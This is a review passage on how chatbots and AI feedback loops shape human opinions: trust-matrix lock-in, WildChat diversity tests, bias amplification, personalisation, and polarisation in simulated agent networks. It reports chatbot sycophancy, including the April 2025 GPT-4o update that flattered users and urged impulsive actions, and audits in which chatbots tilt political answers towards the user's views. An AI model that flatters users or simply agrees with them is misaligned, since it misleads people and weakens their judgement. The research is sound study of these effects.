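Qiu and colleagues write the same thing with a trust matrix, in which each row lists how much one participant trusts each of the others. With one AI and three people, it is a table of four rows and four columns. The AI comes first, and the zeros between people mean that they do not talk to each other:

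| | AI | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI trusts | 0 | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_1$ |
| Ana trusts | $\lambda_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben trusts | $\lambda_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo trusts | $\lambda_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spectral radius of this matrix is the factor by which circulating confidence eventually grows or shrinks per round. To find it for any number of people, suppose that $a$ and $h$ both grow by a factor $\eta$ each round, so that $\eta a = (N-1)\lambda_1 h$ and $\eta h = \lambda_2 a$. Multiplying these gives $\eta^2 = (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, so the spectral radius is $\sqrt{(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2}$. The square root appears because confidence takes two rounds to pass from a person to the AI and back.

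With 100 people and one AI, a small difference in trust changes the outcome:

| Trust in both directions | $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ | Factor per round | Factor over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 1.1 | 117 |

At 0.09, old confidence fades and new measurements continue to matter, so everyone's aggregate belief converges on the truth. People end up about 5.7 times as confident as their own measurements would justify. This isn't excessive, because perfectly pooling all 101 participants' evidence would justify 101 times the confidence that one person's measurements do.

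At 0.11, circulating confidence grows by 10% a round, while private evidence grows by only one measurement per participant. New measurements soon carry almost no weight. However long the process continues, about 60% of the weight in the final belief comes from the first ten rounds. The aggregate belief then has zero probability of converging on the true value, although confidence in it grows without limit. (The published theorem states this for the private average, but that average converges on the truth in any case. The proof concerns the aggregate belief.)

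"False" here means only "not exactly right". In the 0.11 example, the lasting error is typically about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because the early errors of 101 participants mostly cancel out. A large error would require mistakes that many people share, or a truth that changes after the belief has locked in, and the model includes neither. The model's more worrying result is that people stop learning from new evidence.

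The threshold may also be harder to reach than it looks. Trust of just over 0.1 in both directions is enough for 100 people only because the AI adds up their reports. If it averaged them, so that $\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1)$, the product would equal $\lambda_2$, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves to reach the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on users work against lock-in.

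In a related model, the danger comes from retraining too quickly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to DeGroot's averaging model and gives each person only one private signal, at the start. People reach consensus with or without the AI, so the paper measures learning by how close that consensus is to the simple average of the original signals. If the AI updates slowly enough, a range of weights on its training data improves learning across a broad set of networks. If it updates too quickly, no such range exists, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. Separate AIs trained on local or topic-specific groups improve learning in all the environments studied, and replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

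### The simulation with language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and gave its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs according to an assigned level of trust. A larger model scored every belief from 0 to 1.

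The group's opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started in two camps with an overall average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9.

The mathematical model doesn't predict this. Its participants only take weighted averages, so two balanced camps should meet near the middle. The language model's bias is a likely explanation. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that connected agents typically reached a consensus that depended on the topic and the model's biases, and little on their initial opinions. A run that hid the group's beliefs from the authority would show how much of the convergence requires a feedback loop.

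The prompts also made extreme agreement more likely by presenting the authority as an expert and instructing the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance. In one published exchange, an agent thought that Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy. The authority told it that Ginsburg had shown resilience and dedication. The agent had only "slightly elevated" trust in the authority, but immediately decided that her resilience justified staying on the Court. Few real people with a firm opinion would change it so easily.

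### The test on WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, collected over a year on a website offering OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers predicted that users' messages would become less diverse over time. They also predicted that the trend in diversity would turn downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, because the newer version would have been trained on more recent human data.

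They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then arranged them in a tree of increasingly general clusters. The main analysis uses the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. For two randomly chosen concepts $u$ and $v$, let $S$ be the number of concepts in the smallest cluster that contains both, and let $T$ be the size of the whole tree. Diversity is then

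$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E[T/S]}{\log T}$$

where $E$ is the average over pairs. In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ is 1 if every pair has only the whole tree in common, and 0.5 if every pair shares a cluster of 1,000 concepts.

Concept diversity measures what people write about, not what they think about it. A message calling abortion murder and one calling it a right can both contribute the concept "abortion". Concept diversity could therefore fall while opinions stayed as far apart or even polarised.

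The test at version changes uses a regression kink design. It fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. If diversity had been rising by 0.001 a month and began to fall by 0.002 a month on the day of the switch, the kink would be -0.003. Most other influences, such as users' growing experience with chatbots, change gradually and should not change the slope abruptly on that day.

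On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three switches with data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence from the second GPT-3.5 switch is less convincing, because only two of six diversity measures declined significantly and one rose. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

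Anything else that changed on the same day could also produce a kink. A new version may attract different users or be useful for different tasks. To address this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each user's identity, language, average message length and other characteristics. Version updates had a negative estimated effect on all six measures, but only two estimates were statistically significant. The p-value was 0.07 on the main measure, which had data from 181 users.

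Even if new versions did cause users to narrow what they ask about, that would not prove a feedback loop. A new version might write shorter answers, refuse more requests or be better at programming, and any of these could have that effect. The analysis doesn't measure what the new versions learned from users. It also depends on people on this website resembling GPT users in general, since OpenAI may not have trained on their conversations.

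Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised trials. AI companies could run these most easily, but outside researchers could also run them with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers. To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, a trial would have to compare models retrained on users' feedback with models updated in the same way but without that feedback.

### Do people absorb an AI's bias?

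*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best experimental evidence for this part of the loop. Across experiments with 1,401 people, it found that an AI could amplify a small human bias and pass it on to other people.

In the first experiment, 50 people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. For each group, new participants then made their own judgement, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their mind. Their initial judgements became more biased, going from 49.9% "more sad" before the interaction to 61.4% in its last block.

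The classifier amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. If the training labels were entirely random except that 53% were "sad", a system that always answered "sad" would be right 53% of the time, while one that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would be right only $0.53^2 + 0.47^2$, or 50.2%, of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on such labels, it answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias without amplifying it.

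They also ran a version in which people learned from other people, and the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person. Both the AI and other people had more influence when presented as an AI than when presented as a person. The AI's more consistent bias and people's view of AI therefore both seem to matter.

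Accurate algorithms can also improve people's judgments. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while one that exaggerated the answer by about 25 points increased their own bias by about 2 points. Participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. A further experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose pictures of financial managers showed white men 85% of the time. After seeing these pictures, people were more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

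These are strong experiments, but they concern quick judgements, not political or moral convictions. Nobody retrained the AI on data from the people it had influenced, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) still describes this closed loop as unstudied. The face experiment shows a common shift towards one answer, which doesn't establish that people's judgements became more similar.

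### Similar wording and similar ideas

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review further evidence that language models make people's writing alike, including studies reporting that stylistic variation has declined on Reddit and in scientific writing. They attribute this partly to training that rewards predicting the most probable next word, which favours common expressions over rare ones. The resulting norm is skewed towards English-speaking and wealthier populations, because they supply a disproportionate share of the data. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that people's writing converges in style even across model families, so using models from different companies may not help much.

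Burtch (2026) points out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* that similar wording does not necessarily mean similar ideas. He studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices. Programmers often pick 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and the share who did so rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026. The code itself also became more similar, but Burtch found no significant convergence in how contestants approached the problems.

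Burtch suggests that people still choose the method themselves and leave routine details to the AI. His evidence does not completely rule out convergence in methods, because contests with more AI-written code had slightly more similar approaches on one of his two measures. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something that others have missed. Someone who asks a chatbot what to think about a new tax may leave the judgment itself to the chatbot.

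In the "Artificial Hivemind" study of models' own outputs, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. The answers formed only two main clusters, and most compared time to a river. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study has no matched human baseline. People given the same prompt might also mostly choose a river, in which case the models would not be unusually uniform.

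### One shared view or separate camps

Homogenisation and division into camps are rival predictions because one brings people's opinions closer together and the other moves them further apart. Which is more likely depends largely on whose feedback each model learns from. When Törnberg and colleagues pooled the feedback for their two copies, the political divergence almost disappeared, but in the lock-in model, pooling also connects everyone to the same loop.

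Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, compare shared and personalised models directly. Their mathematical model concerns writing style, but the mechanism could apply to opinions. Each writer has a preferred style and also adapts to an AI with strength $\lambda$. If everyone shares one AI, the differences between writers shrink to $1-\lambda$ times the differences between their preferred styles. If everyone has a personalised AI that takes a share $\rho$ of its feedback from its own user and the rest from the population, the factor is

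$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, a shared AI leaves 20% of the original differences, while a personalised one leaves 33% at $\rho = 0.5$ and all of them at $\rho = 1$.

If everyone adapts to the shared AI equally strongly, retraining it on its users' writing doesn't reduce these differences any further and only moves the common style towards the average of what users prefer. In this model, homogenisation comes from sharing an AI, so stopping the retraining would not prevent it. This makes the WildChat results harder to interpret, because people could become more similar just by using the same new version.

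In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, personalisation preserves differences but cannot enlarge them, because the factor is never above 1. Some other influence is needed to move camps further apart, such as a chatbot that exaggerates what its user already thinks. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that chatbots which consistently over-align with their users could create personalised echo chambers. In a simulation of group opinions, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that personalisation had no meaningful effect unless the model was also instructed to be agreeable or disagreeable. A neutral model had a stronger moderating effect on like-minded groups, which otherwise tended to become more extreme, than on mixed groups. Some convergence may therefore be beneficial.

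Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would just replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their own formula implies that the small ones are harder to create. With one person and one AI, $N$ is 2 and lock-in requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, so at least one of them must give the other's reports more than full weight. With 100 people sharing an AI, trust of slightly over 0.1 in both directions is enough.

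*The social consequences of AI delegation* lists other conditions that matter: the number of providers, the similarity of their models, the variety of prompts, and how often people follow the advice. A shared view is more likely if many people follow a few similar models. Having several providers would not necessarily prevent this, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies bias people's posts in largely similar directions. Contact between people may preserve variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks of AIs revising stories lost diversity, while networks that included people kept a better balance between diversity and creativity. It also cites preliminary evidence that mixed networks of people and AIs end up less polarised.

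Both outcomes can occur at different scales. For example, if four people have opinions of -0.6, -0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and one AI pulls them all to their common average, they end at 0. If each side instead uses its own AI, which learns only from the two people on that side and pulls them to their average, the four end at -0.4, -0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Each pair now agrees and there are two clear opinion clusters, but the averages of the two sides are no further apart than before.

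## Chatbots that adapt to the individual user

Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question may get different answers. If each answer leans towards what the user already thinks, a single chatbot could keep its users' opinions apart, even without separate left-wing and right-wing models. Audits show that some deployed chatbots adapt to a user's politics, though they differ greatly in how they do it and on which topics. There is less evidence about how this affects people's opinions. Most of it comes from single conversations, and where researchers checked again later, most of the effects had faded.

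### How one chatbot gives many answers

ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, a text about themselves that the software adds to every conversation. The memory feature works similarly, but the software chooses what to keep. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, found this choice hard to predict. ChatGPT stored nothing when they typed short political statements up to ten times, but it saved a detailed note after an eight-message discussion of the reasons for supporting abortion rights. A chatbot can also adapt without stored information, because a user's messages often reveal their politics.

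Training on user approval, by contrast, changes the model's weights for everyone. It can still lead to different answers for different users through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Suppose half the users are Democrats and half are Republicans, and each prefers the answer that agrees with their party 70% of the time. Across all users, a left-leaning answer wins half its comparisons, so the model learns no political lean. But an answer that agrees with whoever is asking wins 70% of the time. In the preference formula given earlier, this is a score advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training then favours agreement wherever the conversation reveals the user's politics. Pooling feedback, which almost eliminated the divergence between separately trained models, does not remove this advantage.

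An agreeable chatbot can make a user's opinion more extreme only if it exaggerates that opinion or supplies new arguments for it. It can more easily make the user more confident, through the same double counting as in the lock-in model. Extremity and confidence therefore need separate measures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a chatbot learning sycophancy from user approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

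The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. Automated tests before the release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

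The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured approval, and the model had been trained partly to win approval. The company said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is good evidence that training on approval can make a deployed chatbot sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. It is not evidence that users' opinions changed, since the faulty version was in use for only a few days and OpenAI reported no measurements of what users believed.

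### Scripted users with different politics

Whether current chatbots agree with users about politics depends on the system and the topic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed their views over seven messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. The study ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity, or 7,500 in total, and two language models scored the answers.

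The table shows the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The averages exclude answers that took no position, including those that set out both sides without endorsing either.

| System | Answers without a position | Range of averages across user identities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
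| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | too few answers for most identities |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

GPT-5.5 answered almost everyone and adapted to both liberals and conservatives, though its answers to strongly conservative users were only moderate on average. Grok adapted mainly to conservatives and gave liberals answers near the middle or somewhat to the right of it. Claude varied mainly in how often it took a position, which it did in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or fewer of its answers to anyone else. Some of those answers favoured abortion rights and others favoured restrictions, so Claude treated users unequally, but this is not clear evidence that it agreed with the strongly conservative ones.

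Some chatbots moved towards the user's views even though they later declined to take sides. DeepSeek avoided most direct questions about abortion, but its replies had already shifted towards users while they were still explaining their views. The last of these replies averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals. Mistral's replies showed a similar pattern.

On the other topics, the systems behaved differently:

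- On Catalan independence, Claude declined to take a position 96% of the time, whoever asked. DeepSeek answered most users and adapted to them, while Grok leaned towards Spanish unity for everyone.
- On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly everyone the scientific consensus. Gemma often avoided answering sceptics, and Grok took the sceptical side outright in about a quarter of its answers to them.
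- All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a sympathetic user.
- All six adapted to the user's taste in pizza, so their restraint on politics was not an inability to adapt.

After the abortion questions, the scripted users asked about gun control, which they had not mentioned before. Only Grok adapted its answers to the identity the user had revealed on abortion. All six systems could place users correctly on a scale from conservative to liberal, so the other five had also inferred the user's general ideology, but they did not adapt their answers about guns to it. Timoneda tested this spillover only on gun control, so it is unclear how widely Grok does this.

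Grok's behaviour also changed between versions. Grok 3, tested with the same scripts in February 2026, adapted to both liberals and conservatives when it answered. By July, Grok 4.3 had largely stopped adapting to liberals. If refusals count as 5, the average answer fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed most of this change.

A chatbot can adapt to its users and still bring their views closer together. Suppose a strong conservative is at 0 on the abortion scale, a strong liberal is at 10, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the average answer GPT-5.5 would give them. They end at about 0.5 and 9.8, and the gap shrinks from 10 to 9.4. If both had instead received 6.79, GPT-5.5's average answer to users it knew nothing about, the gap would have shrunk to 9. GPT's adaptation would slow convergence here but wouldn't cause polarisation. DeepSeek's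 answers to strong conservatives, when it gave any, would barely move them.

Timoneda accessed GPT, Claude and Grok through developer interfaces and ran the other three locally, so the consumer apps may behave differently. The models also adapted using only the current conversation, without stored memory.

### What memory adds

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested memory and custom instructions in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. They gave it Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. In new chats, they asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic one. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. Answers without any persona most resembled those for the Democratic persona with custom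 instructions, which fits other findings that ChatGPT leans left by default.

These are mostly differences of emphasis, and with so few accounts and questions, chance could explain some of them. They are in the same direction as the Algorithms+Elections Project's finding that turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers slightly towards the user's party.

Memory had a much larger effect in a benchmark designed to reveal its misuse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models 1,700 questions based on 20 people's long-term conversations, with and without added memory systems. Memory reduced overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. These figures do not measure sycophancy alone, because just over half of the questions tested for repetitive answers and others tested for irrelevant personal references. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false factual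 claims fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system. Its score for not siding with the user on moral and social dilemmas fell from 83 to between 43 and 51.

The memory systems often retrieved notes unrelated to the question, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question. Filtering or compressing the notes helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse.

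OpenAI, by contrast, said in 2025 that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. These claims could both be true, because the benchmark uses questions designed to invite agreement and memory systems other than ChatGPT's. It shows that memory can make models more sycophantic, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### What happens to people's opinions

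A chatbot can reinforce users' views without knowing anything about them. According to Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed that, even if the model is designed to be neutral, search systems built on language models can increase polarisation and lead to selective exposure, in which people mostly encounter information that fits their views. One likely reason is that users phrase their questions in ways that reflect their views. Someone who asks why nuclear power is dangerous will read different arguments from someone who asks why it is safe.

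Other experiments varied how agreeable the chatbot was. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a study by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), which found that sycophantic AI increased attitude extremity and overconfidence. This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot's agreement can make people's views more extreme.

Sycophancy may also affect personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic answer about a conflict, and in the other they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a review by Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, summarises findings by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic chatbots made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship,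 yet people trusted and preferred these chatbots.

In a conversation between a person and a chatbot that disagree, the chatbot seems to give way more. The experiment in *Beyond One-Way Influence* set GPT-4o to argue against each participant on one of 50 controversial topics for at least ten minutes. A comparison group only read an opposing statement. The table shows the average size of the change in opinion on a five-point scale:

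| Group | Change in people's opinions | Change in the chatbot's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement only | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The differences between the groups of people were not statistically significant. The chatbots moved towards the user, usually to a more neutral position, and users noticed only part of this change. The paper concludes that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides. But the averages and standard deviations in the results table imply a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference between the two chatbots, so chance could explain it.

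The measure also counts a person who moved one point towards the chatbot the same as one who moved one point away, so the figures for people can't show whether anyone became more extreme. Without memory, the chatbot would argue its original side again in the next conversation.

### Chatbots that disagree

If agreement reinforces people's opinions, a chatbot that disagrees with them might make those opinions easier to change. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion with a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or presented both sides. People who talked to the opposing chatbot were more likely to change their opinion in the later discussion with another person, but they trusted the chatbot less. People who talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language in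 that discussion.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of disagreement and party membership separately. In the study, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans exchanged up to four messages with a chatbot. It claimed to belong to the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant had chosen.

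Affective polarisation, again measured as a gap in warmth, was 5.3 points lower on a 100-point scale when people talked to an agreeable chatbot from the other party rather than an agreeable one from their own. It was 3.1 points lower when the chatbot was from their own party but disagreed with them, mostly because people felt cooler towards their own side. A disagreeing chatbot from the other party also seemed to reduce polarisation, but this effect disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified its stance.

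All these comparisons use the agreeable chatbot from the participant's own party as the baseline, and every participant talked to a chatbot, so the comparisons alone don't establish whether the unexpected conversations reduced animosity or the agreeable one increased it. The relative difference may matter more to a company deciding how agreeable to make its product.

The participants' own positions hardly changed, and agreement did not make them more extreme than disagreement did. This is hard to reconcile with Rathje and colleagues' result on extremity. One possible reason is that a few messages are unlikely to change someone's position on an issue they already care about.

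In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) instructed chatbots to represent a typical member of the other party. Across five studies with 3,960 people, partisans were much less averse to talking to such a chatbot than to a real opponent. In one study, participants then chose between a real conversation with someone from the other party and a few minutes of thinking about their own death. Of those who had talked to the chatbot representing the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot.

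The chatbots expressed more extreme views than the real partisans they represented. They still corrected misperceptions about environmental views, because Democrats had thought Republicans cared even less about the environment than the Republican chatbot portrayed. A language model's exaggerated portrayal of the other side can therefore help people whose own picture is even more exaggerated, but it might mislead people who are already well informed.

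The effects of these conversations did not last long. In a study of 1,104 Democrats, Lira Luttges and colleagues found that five minutes with a Republican chatbot raised warmth towards Republicans by almost 10 points. A week later, the estimated difference was 1 point and no longer statistically significant, though a rank-based analysis detected a small remaining effect. When Kim and colleagues surveyed their participants again after at least four weeks, the differences in affective polarisation had disappeared.

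Users may also not want this remedy. On a five-point scale, participants in the study by Kim and colleagues were 0.8 points less satisfied with a disagreeing chatbot from their own party than with an agreeing one. A company that trained on satisfaction ratings would probably remove the disagreement, much as OpenAI's training on ratings appears to have made GPT-4o agree with users more. Ghosh and colleagues suggest showing several personas with different perspectives side by side, instead of a single voice that either agrees or disagrees with the user. They offer no new data on whether people would use such an interface or change their minds because of it.

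### More partisan comments in a politer tone

Chatbots can also affect public debate by helping people write. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 6.9 million posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum. It compares the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier.

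After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average shift would move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less toxic and hostile. The ideological shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed more signs of help from a language model. Comments with such signs tended to echo the post they replied to. This moderated disagreement between the parties but strengthened agreement within them, and the second effect was larger.

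Wang and colleagues had no direct record of who used ChatGPT and relied partly on a detector from 2019. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human-written, although three quarters of the months studied came before ChatGPT's release. The 30% of comments labelled as LLM-assisted therefore probably include many that people wrote alone. Hostility also fell in comments labelled as human-written. The researchers attribute this to changing norms of conversation, but another change on the forum could have had the same effect.

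The study also measures language rather than beliefs. It scores comments by their use of phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "estate tax" or "death tax". A language model that repeats the wording of a post can make a comment more partisan by this measure without changing what its author thinks. People can also write politer comments without disliking the other party any less.

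### Why repeated private use remains the gap

None of these studies follows people who use the same personalised chatbot for months. The audits measure agreement using scripted users instead of real people. The experiments on extremity, confidence and animosity have real participants, but mostly measure the effect of one conversation. Wang and colleagues cover three months after ChatGPT's release, but only observe public posts.

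Frequent use could matter a great deal even if each effect fades quickly. In the rank-based analysis by Lira Luttges and colleagues, about 21% of the effect on warmth remained after a week. If it faded at a constant rate, about 80% would carry over from one day to the next. If every new conversation also added the same amount, one conversation a week would build up to about 1.3 times the effect of a single conversation, while one a day would build up to 5 times. Later conversations probably add less than the first, so the real figure may be much lower. The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, and many people talk to a chatbot every day.

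Users who share extreme opinions privately with a sycophantic chatbot may not meet the objections they might get on a forum. However, most chatbot conversations are probably not about politics, and users still hear other views elsewhere.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* calls for research on how small shifts accumulate over days or weeks. AI companies could do this by randomly selecting some regular users and either switching off memory or making the chatbot less agreeable for them. They could survey both these users and those whose chatbot stayed the same about their opinions and confidence, before the change and several months after it. Outside researchers could run a smaller version by giving participants their own chatbot for the same period.

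## Simulated social networks of language-model agents

In simulated societies of language-model agents, researchers can control who talks to whom over many rounds, which is hard to do with real chatbot users. The agents often split into like-minded groups. Their freedom to choose contacts contributes to the split, but so do the prompts and the underlying model. It is doubtful how much we can learn about people from these simulations.

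The central study is the simulation by Piao and colleagues. Their 2025 preprint described "human-like" polarisation. The journal version, *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), drops that phrase from its title and makes more cautious claims.

### How a round works

In each main run, 1,000 agents based on GPT-3.5 discuss one of three issues: party allegiance, gun control or a ban on abortion. The agents have no age, job or life story. Each has one of five opinions, ranging from left to right, and a short text giving reasons for it. The starting opinions roughly follow a bell curve, with 40% of agents neutral, 20% holding each moderate opinion and 10% holding each extreme one.

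Each agent started with about four contacts in a small-world network, which normally consists of tight local groups joined by a few long-range shortcuts. Here the software redirected only about one tie in a thousand, so the network began as almost a plain ring, with each agent linked to its nearest neighbours.

Each round has four steps:

1. The agent writes about 50 words in support of its current opinion.
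2. It sees a contact's opinion and reasons next to its own, and answers whether it would enjoy talking to that person further. If it declines, the software assigns it a random new partner.
3. It writes a short message to win its partner over.
4. It reads the messages from its contacts, chooses one of the five opinions again and gives new reasons, which it carries into the next round.

The software has no rule that makes agents prefer similar partners or move away from the centre, and no fixed threshold like the one in bounded-confidence models.

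### How the agents split

Opinions moved away from the bell curve in fewer than ten rounds. By the end, the share of neutral agents had fallen from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on abortion, and the other agents had split into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. A run with 2,000 agents also polarised. Another run, which began with 80% of agents neutral and none at either extreme, polarised too but took longer.

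Contact within camps rose by 157% to 383%, until it made up between 48.5% and 88.3% of all interactions. Part of this increase would occur even if no agent chose partners by opinion. With 30% of agents on each side, 18% of random interactions would be within a camp, and that share grows as neutral agents join a camp. Piao and colleagues got a better baseline in a later test, when they made agents in the polarised party-allegiance simulation talk to random partners. Same-camp contact fell from about 48% to about 28%, so the agents' own choices account for roughly 20 percentage points, even on the issue where the camps were least separate.

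The preprint compares these figures with Facebook data. The median agent had 48.2% of its interactions with like-minded agents, and 29.1% of agents had more than three quarters of theirs with like-minded agents. For Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues had found 50.4% and 20.6%. The similarity is not very strong evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the simulated figures depend on how long the simulation runs and which issue the agents discuss.

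Agents whose same-camp contacts were more radical than they were became more extreme, by an average of about 0.2 to 0.7 steps on the five-step scale. The researchers call this consistent with the echo chamber effect, but a moderate agent would also move towards radical neighbours if it simply averaged its opinion with theirs. Averaging is a weaker explanation for why the whole population moved away from neutral. The average distance from neutral started at 0.8 steps, and the reported effects imply that it reached about 1.3 on party allegiance. Piao and colleagues attribute this outward shift to accumulated arguments, since the agents that became more extreme had also collected more reasons for their side.

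Between 7.4% and 10.2% of interactions were with opponents, and these didn't consistently make agents more moderate. Some agents became more extreme after meeting opponents, which the researchers compare to the backfire effect reported in studies of people. The evidence that opposing messages caused this change is weak. Only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents were affected, according to the preprint's supplement, and some averages are based on as few as 22 interactions. The researchers also set the model to produce fairly random output, so a few agents would probably have become more extreme whatever they read.

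### Why the camps leaned left

In the first simulations, the left-leaning camp was larger on all three issues. To find out why, the researchers paired agents that already shared an opinion and had one try to persuade the other of it. This should not make any agent change sides, but right-leaning agents occasionally did, while left-leaning agents never did.

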